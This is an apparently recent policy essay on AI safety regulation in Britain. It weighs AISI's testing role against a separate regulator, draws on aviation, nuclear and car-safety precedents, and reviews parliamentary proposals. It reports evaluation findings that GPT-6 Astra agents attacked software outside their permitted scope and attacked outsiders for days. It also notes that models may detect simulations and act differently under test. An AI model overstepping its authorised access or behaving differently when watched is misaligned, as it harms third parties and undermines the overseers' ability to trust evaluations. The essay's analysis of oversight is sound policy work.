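Deeper investigations take even longer. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR spent eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October, examining whether Anthropic's use of AI was speeding up its own research. Anthropic gave it internal data, results from unreleased models and interviews with staff. Even with this access, METR's estimate was wide. It estimated that the company was improving its models at about twice the earlier pace, but thought the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times.

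### Eight weeks in a laboratory

Evaluators can test whether AI helps people do something dangerous by running an experiment with real people. UK AISI's *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* describes the aim as a "grounded assessment" of what models add to what a bad actor could already do.

The largest public experiment of this kind in biology shows how slow such experiments are. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of 153 people with very little laboratory experience, of whom 77 were randomly assigned to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Over eight weeks in summer 2025, in 39 four-hour sessions, participants attempted tasks modelled on producing a virus from its genetic sequence. The AI models ran without safety classifiers.

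Four people with AI (5.2%) completed the core sequence, compared with five people without it (6.6%). The researchers had planned for success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without, and so few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit from AI. The researchers calculated that it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Other results favored the AI group. In the cell culture task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. So the models of mid-2025 probably didn't make beginners several times better at this work, but the trial doesn't show whether they helped modestly or not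 at all. The researchers also warn against using the trial to estimate the worst case, since people with more skill or better tools might get more out of a model.

The trial's sessions began in June 2025 and the results came out in February 2026. OpenAI released GPT-5 while the trial was running. Anthropic, which says it supported an extensive laboratory trial, complains that more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. A law that required this evidence before every release would delay each model by most of a year, and the answer might still be unclear. A firm answer would require a trial with many more people.

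Such trials would be more useful for calibrating cheaper tests such as benchmarks. Hong and colleagues found that models scored well on biology benchmarks but gave limited help to people doing lab work. Knowing the size of that gap helps evaluators interpret the next model's scores, although the gap may change as models improve and people get better at using them.

### Rules that need an accurate score

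Banning products that score above a fixed level is about the most demanding use of these tests. Near that score, a small error can reverse the decision, either keeping a useful product from hospitals and businesses or allowing a dangerous one to be sold with an official pass.

Many other duties don't need an accurate score. A developer can give testers access to a model whether its horizon is 11 hours or 71. It can report that its agents broke into another company's database, whatever the benchmarks predicted. It can also publish a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Readers can then question the tests, which is harder when they see only a passing result.

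| Rule | What officials have to establish | Cost of a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Give testers access | The developer is covered by the law | Unnecessary testing |
| Report incidents | A serious incident happened | Needless or missing reports |
| Publish a safety case | The developer published one with the required contents | A weak case stands until someone criticises it |
| Repair a demonstrated flaw | Testers can reproduce the flaw and it matters in real use | Engineering time |
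| Add safeguards when nobody can rule out a danger | The tests leave serious doubt | The cost of the safeguards |
| No release above a fixed score | The model's true score | A safe model blocked or a dangerous one sold |

Even the lighter duties need a threshold, or they would apply to every start-up. The EU's computing threshold is crude but predictable, which is good enough when a developer covered by mistake only has to do some extra paperwork and testing. How accurate a rule needs to be depends largely on the consequences for companies it wrongly covers.

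Tests are much better at showing that a model is dangerous than at showing that it is safe. If a tester bypasses a safeguard, another tester can repeat the attack. If nobody bypasses it, the safeguard may be sound or the testers may have missed something. AISI's September finding that Astra attacked software outside the permitted scope is evidence of a flaw. A regulator wouldn't need to know exactly how often this happens before requiring better monitoring, but it would need to show that the problem could occur outside a simulation and with the normal safeguards on.

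A law could also require safeguards when tests leave serious doubt. Anthropic has voluntarily applied stricter safeguards when it couldn't tell whether a model had crossed a capability threshold, and it found the burden reasonable. It doubts this will hold for more capable models, because some of the safeguards they need may be impossible for one company to achieve alone. A precautionary rule would then be close to a ban, so the size of the error in test results would matter again.

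A duty to publish a safety case can also turn into a licensing system. If the regulator only checks that the developer has published one, it doesn't need a reliable test. But if it can reject the safety case and stop the launch, it is licensing releases and has to judge whether the evidence is good enough. The legislature should make clear which power it is giving the regulator.

### Powers that don't have to wait

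Parliament could require access, information, incident reports and published safety cases now. That the science is young is a reason to adopt these duties early, because they would give evaluators more evidence. According to Infobae, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful in the Anthropic study, saying that it could help other developers move faster. The public therefore has to trust METR's judgement more than it should. A regulator with a legal right to the full evidence could at least check that judgement, even if it had to keep the details secret.

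These duties would still leave the release decision with the developer. Developers have fixed weaknesses that voluntary testing exposed, so the Ada Lovelace Institute goes too far in calling evaluations "meaningless" without the power to block dangerous models. But the developers could also have left those weaknesses unfixed.

Some powers to intervene could also take effect now. A regulator could order a company to repair a flaw that independent testers had reproduced, or suspend a model after a serious incident. Neither power would depend on a fixed test score, although suspension would often come after some harm had occurred. The regulator would need to publish its grounds and allow a quick appeal in both cases, because it can misread an incident.

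A general power to approve or refuse every release is harder to justify on present evidence. The Ada Lovelace Institute compares such a power with medicines regulation, where companies must satisfy a regulator before selling a product. But the institute also says that testers of medicines can be fairly confident about how people will use the product, which is much less true of a general-purpose model. A regulator that had to approve each model would often have weak grounds for either decision.

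Waiting until the science is ready can easily become a permanent excuse, though, because nobody has said what would count as ready. A legislature could pass the approval power now but delay its start until evaluators met a published standard. For instance, separate teams might have to test the same model and agree, within a stated margin, on which side of the line it falls. The June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol would have failed that standard, because a single team got either 11 hours or more than 270 from the same set of runs.

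## How aviation, nuclear power and car safety divided testing from rule-making

Decades before frontier AI models existed, governments had to decide who should test aircraft, reactors and cars and who should make the rules for them, and they separated different jobs in each industry. The United States keeps aviation accident investigation apart from regulation. A single agency both promoted and regulated American nuclear power until Congress split it. European car safety has a public rating alongside a legal minimum. Any argument about AISI that relies on one of these cases needs to take into account which jobs were separated.

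### An investigator beside a regulator

When an airliner crashes in the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) works out why and recommends changes. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates aviation, decides whether to make them compulsory. The NTSB (2007) describes itself much as AISI does, as "not a regulatory agency" whose "major product is the safety recommendation".

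Congress took half a century to arrive at this arrangement. According to the NTSB's *History of The National Transportation Safety Board*, Congress gave the investigation of air accidents to the Commerce Department in 1926. In 1967 it created the board as an independent agency within the new Department of Transportation, which also housed the FAA, so the board might have to blame its own department for a crash. The NTSB's *We Are All Safer* (2005) dates the board's full independence to 1 April 1975. In the act that separated the board from the department, Congress reasoned that the board would have to criticise other agencies and couldn't do this properly while it belonged to one.

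American law protects the board's independence but doesn't let it order changes. Its five members serve five-year terms, and no more than three can come from one party. It can subpoena witnesses and documents. The transportation secretary must respond to its recommendations to the department within 90 days and explain any refusal. Courts may not admit its accident reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages, which gives companies less reason to obstruct an investigation.

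AISI has no comparable statutory protection. The duty to reply would probably be the easiest to copy. A minister or developer warned by AISI would have to say what they intended to do about it, but AISI would still not be giving orders.

Most of the board's recommendations are accepted. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation Acceptance Rates by Year* (2009) lists a rate of 80.5% for 1988, 82.2% for 2008, and between 80.9% and 82.5% for every year in between. Figures this steady are probably running totals rather than separate results for each year. The board has now issued more than 15,800 recommendations, 131 of them in 2025, according to the NTSB's *Safety Recommendations*. The rate counts a clearer maintenance manual the same as an expensive redesign, and accepted recommendations may not be carried out quickly. The board may also avoid making recommendations it knows nobody will accept.

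Even so, recipients have agreed to about four in five recommendations from the board, which can't punish them. But a manufacturer that ignores the board knows that the FAA may turn the recommendation into a rule. Britain has given AISI a similar role to the board's for frontier models without creating an equivalent of the FAA, so the board's record is better evidence for a tester beside a regulator than for a tester alone.

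The board also has the advantage that crashes are hard to miss. They leave wreckage and flight recordings, and other aircraft of the same type keep flying, so a repair protects later passengers. An AI agent can attack outsiders for days before anyone notices, as AISI's own agents did in July, and the developer may have replaced the model before an investigator finishes. An accident board for AI would need developers to report incidents and keep logs, and a legal right to see those logs. It could investigate the first disaster of any kind only after it happened, while tests before release are supposed to prevent it.

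### The agency that promoted what it regulated

The US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) developed nuclear weapons, promoted commercial nuclear power and regulated its safety. According to a history published by its successor, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the first two jobs took most of the AEC's attention and resources.

A shorter history by the NRC describes how this affected one safety problem, emergency cooling. In late 1970 and early 1971, researchers in Idaho tested whether it would work if a reactor lost its water. They heated a simulated core nine inches long, let the water escape through a break and injected emergency coolant. Steam pressure blocked the flow, and about 90% of the coolant ran out through the same break without reaching the core.

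The experiment was a poor model of a power reactor, whose core was 144 inches long, and the AEC's regulatory staff did not think it proved existing designs unsafe. But the AEC tried to keep the results from the public and withheld them from the congressional committee that oversaw it. At the time, the AEC was asking President Nixon to support a new type of reactor, the fast breeder, and had already moved money to the breeder from safety research on existing reactors. Utilities were also pressing the AEC for quicker licences. News of the tests got out, and the hearings that followed lasted 135 days and filled more than 22,000 pages.

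The AEC's double role also damaged its credibility when it did act. In June 1971 it proposed design objectives that would in effect cut permitted radioactive releases from plants by a factor of about 100. Industry protested, but many critics doubted that the AEC would enforce the objectives.

By 1974 both sides wanted change. The Senate Committee on Government Operations' *Energy Reorganization Act of 1974* (1974) cited growing criticism of a "basic conflict" between regulating the industry and promoting its technology. It reported that in 1969 regulation got $9 million, or 3.8%, of the AEC's $239 million budget for civilian reactor development and regulation. The share had reached 14% by 1974, but the committee still thought the regulatory division "weak and undernourished". The division had one laboratory, worth $1.7 million, while the AEC's technical facilities were worth $9.7 billion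 in total.

Safety was one motive for separating the regulation of nuclear power from its promotion, and speed was presumably another. After the 1973 oil embargo, Nixon wanted an agency that could concentrate on licensing nuclear plants. According to the NRC, supporters and critics of nuclear power agreed that different agencies should promote and regulate it. Congress passed the split in 1974, and the NRC took over regulation in January 1975. The promotional work went to a new energy research agency, which became part of the Department of Energy in 1977 (Wellock and Boyle, *Atomic Fission*, 2025).

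The committee's report is most useful to the argument about AI where it discusses research. The original bill would have made the new regulator rely on researchers in the promotional agency or on outside contractors. The committee thought this would leave the separation incomplete, so it gave the regulator its own staff to run safety research and guaranteed it access to the promotional agency's information and laboratories.

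So Congress separated regulation from promotion and brought safety research closer to regulation. If anything, the nuclear case supports ControlAI's idea of putting the tester and the regulator in one body rather than keeping them apart. A separate British regulator could rely on AISI more safely than the NRC could have relied on an agency that promoted reactors, but it would still need enough scientists of its own to notice when AISI was wrong.

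The split gave the NRC the final word on safety and made it harder for officials to override safety concerns in order to promote nuclear power, but it did not guarantee competence. In March 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, the operators misread the problem and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half of the reactor's core melted. Over the following days, officials and industry experts contradicted one another about the danger, and the NRC lost much of its credibility.

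The American testing centre has to promote American AI abroad as well as test it, so it comes closer than any other AI body to the AEC's conflict between promotion and safety, even though it regulates nobody. AISI has no such mandate to promote AI. In 1974 Congress responded to the AEC's conflict by putting safety in a separate agency from promotion and giving it more money and its own researchers. A government could do the same for an AI tester, whether or not the tester could fine anyone.

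### Stars without a ban

Euro NCAP, the European New Car Assessment Programme, crashes new cars and publishes a rating of up to five stars, but it can't stop anyone selling a car. The AA's *AA celebrates 20 years of Euro NCAP* (2017) says the first results came out in February 1997 and covered seven small cars. The top score was then four stars. Evo's *Euro NCAP turns 20* reports that the Rover 100 got one star, models from Fiat, Nissan, Vauxhall and Renault got two, and the Ford Fiesta and VW Polo got three.

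Manufacturers attacked the tests, claiming that cars would have to be built like battering rams to pass and that four stars were impossible. Five months later Volvo's S40 got four stars, according to Global NCAP's *Euro NCAP Marks 20th Anniversary Of Life-Saving Crash Tests*. Sales of the Rover 100 collapsed and Rover withdrew it within about six months of the results, though the two-star cars survived.

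The same argument then started again over five-star ratings. In June 2001 the Renault Laguna became the first car to earn five stars, and some people suggested that the requirements were too severe for a small car. A small car, the Renault Modus, earned five stars in November 2004, according to a European Commission review. In What Car?'s *The history of Euro NCAP crash tests*, Matthew Avery, who has worked with the programme since it began, recalls that manufacturers started competing over ratings after the Laguna's success.

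This is good evidence that publishing a rating can change what manufacturers build, and a reason to be sceptical when an industry calls a safety target impossible. It doesn't show that ratings can replace law, because every car Euro NCAP rated already had to meet the legal requirements for sale. A car that merely meets those requirements gets no stars, according to SWOV, the Dutch road safety institute. The law keeps the worst cars off the market, and the stars reward manufacturers for going further. Britain has no equivalent legal minimum for frontier models before release, so a published rating would also have to keep the worst models off the market.

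It is harder to say how many lives the ratings have saved. eDriving's *Euro NCAP crash tests helped save more than 78,000 lives since 1997* repeats the figure in its title, but "helped" leaves open how much the ratings contributed. In Parkers' *Crash test video shows how car safety has improved in 20 years*, the head of the testing company Thatcham Research recalls that many motorists in 1997 still chose not to wear seatbelts. Europe also made tougher crash tests compulsory for new types of car from October 1998. Seatbelts, legal tests and ratings all improved safety over the same years, so a total for the whole period can't show how much each contributed. A better test would compare injuries in similar crashes between cars with high and low ratings. That would show whether the stars measured real safety, but not whether manufacturers would have improved their cars without them.

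Rating AI models would require access to them. Crash testers can buy a car without the manufacturer's cooperation, but the most important tests for severe AI risks depend on the developer's help, because they are run on closed models before release and without their filters.

They would also need tests that the product can't recognise. A car can't recognise a crash test, but Volkswagen programmed its diesel cars to detect emissions tests and run cleaner during them. An AI model may detect a simulation without being programmed to, which was AISI's main caveat about its Astra results.

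The third condition is that buyers care about what the rating measures. Someone choosing a car with more stars is protecting their own family. Global NCAP notes that no car in the early tests scored more than two points for protecting pedestrians, and takes this to suggest that manufacturers weren't designing with pedestrians in mind. The worst risks from frontier models also fall mostly on people other than the buyer. A hospital may well pay more for an AI assistant that attackers can't hijack, since the attack would harm the hospital. It has much less reason to pay for a model that refuses to help a stranger make a pathogen. Ratings would therefore put more pressure on developers to prevent hijacking than to prevent this kind of misuse, and developers would probably need a legal duty to prevent the misuse.

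### A regulator that relied on Boeing

The FAA can keep an aircraft out of passenger service by refusing to certify it, which is the power AISI's critics most want for AI. It certified the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017. Two of the aircraft then crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing all 346 people on board.

The 737 MAX had new software called MCAS that could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. It acted on readings from just one of two sensors. On the Indonesian flight, that sensor gave false readings, and MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times while the pilots fought it, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). False readings triggered the software again on the Ethiopian flight.

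The FAA had not checked the whole design itself. It authorises some of a manufacturer's employees to do certification work on its behalf, and at Boeing a company vice president ran the scheme. AirlineGeeks' *U.S. House Condemns Boeing, FAA in 737 MAX Disasters* reports that investigators found this delegation left the FAA unaware of some of the aircraft's features. JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) lists "culture of concealment" and "conflicted representation" among the factors the committee identified. The second term refers to the position of Boeing employees who were supposed to represent the FAA.

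Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says* reports that the investigators also found that FAA managers had overruled their own technical experts and sided with Boeing on design issues. The investigators blamed "regulatory capture". Democratic staff wrote the House report, so some caution about its tone is reasonable, but they had about 600,000 pages of records and two dozen official interviews, and their findings largely matched those of federal investigators, according to AirlineGeeks.

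Boeing and the FAA both suggested that the certification had complied with FAA rules. The committee found this more troubling, because an aircraft that followed the rules had crashed twice in less than five months. A company can meet every requirement and still sell something dangerous if the requirements rest on a false assumption, in this case about how quickly pilots would react. AI regulators would have to write requirements with far less experience of how AI fails than aviation regulators have of how aircraft fail.

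The 737 MAX case weakens the argument that the power to block releases would by itself make AI safer. A regulator that depends on a developer for its information may approve what the developer wants approved, and so may a regulator with good engineers if its managers don't listen to them. AI regulators would be strongly tempted to delegate work to developers, who know their models best and have hired many of the people who can test them. Private auditors whom developers choose and pay would face a similar conflict of interest.

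This suggests that a regulator should test the most dangerous features itself, and that its technical staff need a way to make their objections public when managers overrule them. It doesn't show that every form of delegation fails. The committee itself noted the "significant advances in aviation safety" of the previous two decades, when the FAA also relied on manufacturers' staff.

An AI regulator would also have to deal with gradual changes to a product, as the FAA does with aircraft, but at a much faster pace. The 737 MAX was the 12th derivative of an aircraft that the FAA first certified in 1967, and the FAA amended the existing certificate rather than issuing a new one. OpenAI went from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra in about three months. If every update needed a full review, the regulator would always be behind, but if updates were exempt, a developer could introduce a dangerous capability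 in one of them.

### Nine industries compared

*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compares nine mostly American systems for auditing high-risk products and companies, including those for aircraft certification, cybersecurity at nuclear plants, medical software, radio devices and company accounts. For each system, it examines who designed the audit, who collected the evidence and who judged it.

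Government bodies did more of this work where the possible harm to outsiders, uncertainty about the risks, the cost of checking a company's claims, and the sensitivity of the information were high. They also did more in industries with only a few large companies, where there is less to audit. They did most of the work in aviation and nuclear cybersecurity, while private auditors did most of it for radio devices, which are numerous, fairly harmless and easy to check.

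Frontier AI resembles the first group in most respects, though Stein and colleagues accept that people disagree about how severe its risks are. They recommend that public bodies take a direct part in the most sensitive tests, such as those that assess national security risks or need access to a model's internal workings. Private auditors under public oversight could review a company's management and security, and run tests that need only ordinary access to the model.

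Stein and colleagues acknowledge that their study describes how industries divide the work and doesn't measure which division is safest. They assume that arrangements work better when the auditor suits the risk. Some of their measures are rough, such as counting news results to gauge public concern. They class aviation as an industry where public bodies are heavily involved at every stage, but in the failed certification of the 737 MAX, the FAA had handed much of the work to Boeing. A government's formal role may therefore reveal little about how much checking its staff actually do.

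They also ask a slightly different question from the one about AISI, namely whether public or private bodies should test AI, and they leave out enforcement. Their "public body" could be AISI as it is now or a regulator with the power to fine. Either would need a guaranteed right of access, which AISI lacks, and many more people than most governments have hired. Stein and colleagues estimate, very roughly, that auditing advanced AI in a jurisdiction the size of the EU or the United States could take hundreds of public employees, more than the EU AI Office has for all of its work.

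## Proposals for a separate AI regulator, and the South Korean law

British governments of both main parties have argued for binding rules on the developers of the most powerful AI models, but neither has introduced a bill. Rishi Sunak's government set up AISI as a body that was not a regulator. Months later, in early 2024, the government's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* proposed "targeted, binding requirements" for highly capable general-purpose models, but set no date for them.

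Greg Clark, who chaired the Commons science committee at the time, thought it right to work through existing regulators. But he wanted the next government to "stand ready to legislate quickly" if any turned out to lack the powers they needed, according to Computer Weekly.

### The promised bill

Labour promised in its July 2024 election campaign to introduce binding regulation for the few companies that develop the most powerful models. That November Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, said he would legislate within the next year. According to TechRepublic's *Fears Grow Over Delay of UK AI Safety Bill*, the bill would have legally required companies to submit models for testing before release, which they had agreed to do voluntarily.

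In January 2025 the UK government told MPs that it would shortly publish a consultation on its proposals. It also promised to put AISI on a statutory footing to strengthen its "voluntary collaboration role" with developers (Society for Computers & Law, *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*, 2025). The two plans could have worked together, although they look contradictory because testing stops being voluntary once a law requires it. The law might have required developers to hand over a model while letting them choose whether to show AISI anything more.

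The government repeatedly delayed the consultation. Chi Onwurah, the Labour MP who chairs the Commons technology committee, warned that the delay might reflect a wish to please the Trump camp, which strongly opposed AI regulation. The planned bill was also narrow. A witness to a parliamentary inquiry said the government had described its scope as "tomorrow's models, not today's", and expected it to do little about systems like ChatGPT.

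By December 2025, MPs knew that no AI bill would come in that session. In a Commons debate, one MP called this "profoundly disappointing" and said that regulating a technology years after it had spread was "damage control" (Parallel Parliament, *AI Safety Debate*, 2025). The MP asked for a comprehensive bill and a stronger statutory remit for AISI. In a Lords debate the following June, a speaker complained that ministers were legislating on cybersecurity but had hesitated over AI safety because they feared impeding growth (Parallel Parliament, 2026). The drafting lapsed, and Keir Starmer left office in July 2026 without introducing an AI bill.

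Andy Burnham's government has been no firmer about legislation. The Joint Committee on Human Rights had asked it for an AI bill, a statutory oversight body and a statutory AISI. In its November reply, the government committed to none of them and said it would keep the existing framework under review, according to Society for Computers & Law's *This week's Tech-law round-up*. A statutory AISI had been government policy less than two years earlier.

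Burnham's language changed at the end of that month, when he told MPs that humans had to remain in control of AI. 10 Downing Street announced a new cabinet committee on AI, chaired by Burnham, and a plan to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety at the G20 summit in November 2027. The announcement covers international standards and does not include a British bill. The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* warns that his timeline could shift dramatically, judging by his first four months in office.

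### What the Commons committee wants

The most detailed British plan for a separate regulator comes from the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee. On 13 October, the committee questioned former OpenAI and Anthropic employees, then representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, and finally AISI and senior officials (*House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks*, 2026). It published its report, the first in a series, on 18 November.

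The companies told MPs that they would not release unsafe models. But the committee heard that the companies use different safety thresholds and judge for themselves whether their models meet them. Former employees said that commercial pressure, contractual restrictions and financial disincentives can discourage staff from raising concerns.

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee says voluntary cooperation has made AISI's work possible and wants to protect that cooperation. But it says cooperation can't guarantee access to new models before release, disclosure of incidents, or action when AISI and a company disagree about a risk. Turning AISI into a regulator might secure all three, but it could put cooperation at risk. The committee would therefore keep AISI as an evaluator and give the enforcement powers to a new statutory body.

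According to the Society for Computers & Law, that body could require independent verification of a developer's safety claims, pause high-risk training and testing, delay or prohibit deployment, and suspend a service whose risks nobody can control. The power to pause training goes further than anything the EU's AI Act clearly allows. It would also be hard to use because, as the committee notes, most of the leading developers are American or Chinese companies outside Britain's jurisdiction. A pause would therefore mainly affect work done in Britain, such as Google DeepMind's in London.

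The report organises its recommendations around ten gaps in British safeguards.

| Gap | What the committee wants |
|---|---|
| No definition of unacceptable harm or risk thresholds | Ministers set the limits, using AISI's evidence |
| No legal right of access to models | Developers give independent evaluators meaningful access |
| No independent check on safety claims | The regulator can require one |
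| Weak controls on training, internal use and containment | Safeguards that apply during development, with a power to pause |
| No required safety evidence before release | Mandatory assessments that outsiders scrutinise |
| No duty to report incidents | Developers report incidents and near misses |
| No power to stop a model | The regulator can delay, prohibit or suspend it |
| Weak safeguards for releases nobody can reverse | Stronger safeguards for models that others can copy |
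| Poor liability and redress | Clear responsibility along the supply chain and a route to compensation |
| Poor protection for whistleblowers | Protected channels for staff |

Several of these proposals don't need a new regulator. Courts could handle liability, and Parliament could protect whistleblowers by changing employment law. The committee also wants a general duty on developers to prevent harm, a framework of digital rights, criminal offences for misusing models and an international convention. It argues that none of these would be enough alone. The general duty could cover dangers that ministers had not thought to define, but developers would learn exactly what it required only when a regulator or court applied it.

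Under this plan, the committee has ministers decide how much risk is acceptable, rather than AISI or the regulator, because ministers answer to Parliament. This seems right in principle, but ministers also want investment from the companies whose limits they would set. The committee says that companies, the public and Parliament are entitled to know who sets the limits and on what evidence. Publishing each limit with its evidence would also make it easier to notice if ministers loosened one to please a developer.

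### From a bad test result to a suspended release

Suppose Parliament passed such a law and a developer then planned to sell a new AI agent in Britain. In this example, ministers have already decided that an agent must not attack other people's computers without authorisation. They have also designated models of this type as high-risk, so the developer must support its safety claims with evidence and give independent evaluators access.

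AISI tests the agent with its cyber classifiers off. In nearly a third of simulated runs, the agent attacks software outside the permitted scope, much as GPT-6 Astra did. AISI reports this to the developer, ministers and the regulator. The developer replies that customers will never see this behaviour because the version on sale has filters and monitoring. Today the developer could launch the agent on the basis of that answer.

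Under the committee's scheme, the regulator could demand independent verification of the answer. An evaluator would test the version meant for sale, with every safeguard on. If the filters stopped the attacks, the launch could go ahead. If some attacks got through, the regulator would have to judge whether they broke the limit ministers had set, and could delay the launch until the developer fixed the problem and the evaluator retested the system.

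Suppose the agent passes and goes on sale, and three months later the developer releases a more capable update. The committee wants any material change in a system's capabilities, safeguards or use to trigger a reassessment. If the attacks reappear and the developer can't control them, the regulator would suspend the service in Britain.

A suspension would also hurt customers, such as a hospital that relied on the agent and would lose access to it, as users of Anthropic's models did in America in June. The law would need to specify how much notice customers get, whether they can keep an older version that passed, which court or tribunal hears the developer's challenge, and whether the suspension stays in force in the meantime. If the appeal were slow, a developer could lose months of sales even if it was right about its safeguards.

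The scheme works badly for open-weight models. Once thousands of people have downloaded a model, the regulator has no service to suspend, so it would have to act before the weights are released. The committee is particularly concerned about Chinese developers, whose open-weight models are cheap, easy to adopt and hard to control after release. A British regulator could do little to stop a company in China from releasing such a model.

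### How ministers and companies have responded

Governments normally have two months to answer a select committee, so a formal reply isn't due until January 2027. Burnham gave a partial reply on 30 November, when he set out four principles (Byrne, 2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*): control at every level, transparency about risks and incidents, independent verification, and a commitment to keep AI a force for good. He suggested that independent experts might work inside the laboratories. Liam Byrne, who chairs the committee, told him the principles echoed many of those in its report.

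The committee's plan overlaps with Burnham's proposals, especially on incident reporting and outside verification, but Burnham didn't say who would enforce them. Under the committee's plan, a developer that refused an independent check would be defying a regulator. Burnham has asked companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with evaluation, which they can turn down.

Byrne pressed Burnham on whether the laboratories would really go along with the principles, pointing out that Anthropic had recently redacted much of the evidence in an outside evaluator's report. Burnham answered that he had spoken to leading companies, including Anthropic, and that some people in the industry thought intervention was needed.

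OpenAI had already called for mandatory national rules in September. TechRadar's *Nowhere in the world, including the UK* reports that the company wants independent assessments and rules for when development should slow or stop, with the duties falling on the biggest companies. In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed laws that include testing, auditing and independent evaluators, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards*. These proposals are general positions on AI law, not replies to the committee, and a company can support regulation while opposing a particular regulator's power to stop its launch.

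TechRadar also suspects some self-interest, because a rich company can afford expensive independent testing more easily than a smaller rival can. This is a reason to exempt small developers, as OpenAI proposes, but a weak reason to reject independent testing. Exempting them wouldn't remove the whole advantage, because a small company that succeeded would eventually have to follow the rules.

### Other designs for Britain

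ControlAI argues that AISI should become the regulator because companies' promises to restrict development when the risk is unacceptable are still voluntary. AISI already has the testers, so the government wouldn't need to build a second expert body. The proposal would have put the regulator under the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which no longer exists. The regulator would now have to be placed where ministers couldn't easily interfere with individual cases.

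In the international version of its proposal, the group would have regulators cover models above set levels of computing power and general intelligence benchmarks. The computing power threshold is easy to apply, but the benchmark threshold would require a score reliable enough to decide which companies the law covers. The errors METR found in its own measurements make that reliability doubtful.

ControlAI has since proposed a much stricter measure, the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, which would prohibit anyone from developing, deploying or operating artificial superintelligence in Britain and create powers to monitor and restrict work that might lead to it. Mondaq's *What Should AI Regulation Look Like* reports that a version has reached Parliament as a private member's bill. Such bills rarely become law without government support. Unlike a ban, a licensing system assumes that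 some advanced models are acceptable, and the licensing authority has to decide which.

The Ada Lovelace Institute would back AISI's testing with legal powers to compel access to models and block their release, even though the tests are still unreliable. When it wrote in 2024, Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic had agreed to give AISI models before release, and testing these models had become AISI's main activity.

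*From Turing to Tomorrow*, published in 2025 by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, proposes a "flexible, principles-based regulator" for the most advanced AI development. A principles-based regulator sets out what companies must achieve, such as keeping the risk of a serious cyberattack low, and lets them choose how. A detailed rule might instead require a particular test that is out of date within a year. GovAI chose this approach because it wants Britain to reduce the risks of AI while using it for economic growth and better public services.

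Regulating by principles seems a better fit for frontier AI than a long rulebook, but it would be harder for the regulator's staff, who would have to decide whether methods they had never seen before were good enough. Companies would also know less in advance about what would pass, and the largest ones could spend more time persuading officials. The Commons committee's plan is compatible with principles, but the defined harms and risk thresholds it calls for would leave companies less room to choose their methods.

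The Tony Blair Institute has changed its emphasis. *Tony Blair Institute AI safety work* describes its earlier proposal for a national laboratory, AI Sentinel, that would become the "brain" of both a British and an international regulator. The institute argued that controlling AI would remain a research problem and needed "an unusually close combination of research and regulation". By 2024 it wanted AISI to be an independent, non-regulatory body that would advance the science of evaluation, promote international standards and support third-party assessments, though it left room for a regulator later. The two positions are compatible if the regulator and the laboratory work closely together, but the earlier one gives a good reason not to separate them too much.

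The Joint Committee on Human Rights wants a single regulator for AI in general, including AI in hiring, policing and prisons. In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), its MPs and peers complain that no one body coordinates the existing regulators and that developers can pass legal liability on to the less powerful organisations using their systems. Their regulator would write codes of practice, set transparency requirements and impose sanctions, with heavier duties for riskier systems, according to ITPro's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*. Ludlam and colleagues object that one body could lack the specialist knowledge to understand uses as different as healthcare and legal services. This objection is much stronger against a regulator for every use of AI than against the Commons committee's regulator for the most dangerous models.

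Others argue that no new regulator is needed, because existing regulators already understand hospitals, banks and broadcasting, and AISI can supply the technical knowledge they lack. In evidence to a parliamentary committee, the government described AISI as complementing the existing regimes and often speaking to Ofcom, so that Ofcom can use its powers before products reach users. Relying on existing regulators avoids the cost of a new body and keeps responsibility with people who know each industry. But it doesn't help much with a model that attacks outsiders during training, because the model isn't yet part of any hospital's or bank's service and may be outside every regulator's remit.

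### Does separation keep developers candid?

In the committee's scheme, AISI's evidence informs the rules that the regulator enforces. A developer's lawyers will therefore assume that anything their client tells AISI could soon reach the regulator, even though the two bodies are separate. This weakens one argument for a separate regulator, which is that developers will tell AISI things they would hide from a body that could fine them.

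Parliament could forbid AISI from sharing what developers tell it in confidence, but the regulator might then allow a launch that AISI knew to be seriously dangerous. A better compromise would let AISI pass on any danger but prevent the regulator from using voluntary disclosures as evidence for a fine. The regulator could still order the developer to fix the problem. This protection would resemble the American rule that keeps NTSB accident reports out of lawsuits for damages. It would preserve only some of the candour, because a developer that feared a delayed launch more than a fine would still have a reason to keep quiet.

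Parliament could also write this protection into a law for a merged body, but it would be less convincing because the same managers would receive the confession and decide on the penalty. Separation therefore helps with candour, but it isn't enough by itself.

### Independence, including from AISI

A body that approves a model has some reason not to discover later that the model was dangerous. If AISI could license releases, its staff might have to publish research showing that AISI had made a mistake. A separate AISI could criticise the regulator's decisions, as the NTSB can criticise the FAA. It would need protection to do so, including a budget the regulator didn't control and the right to publish its findings.

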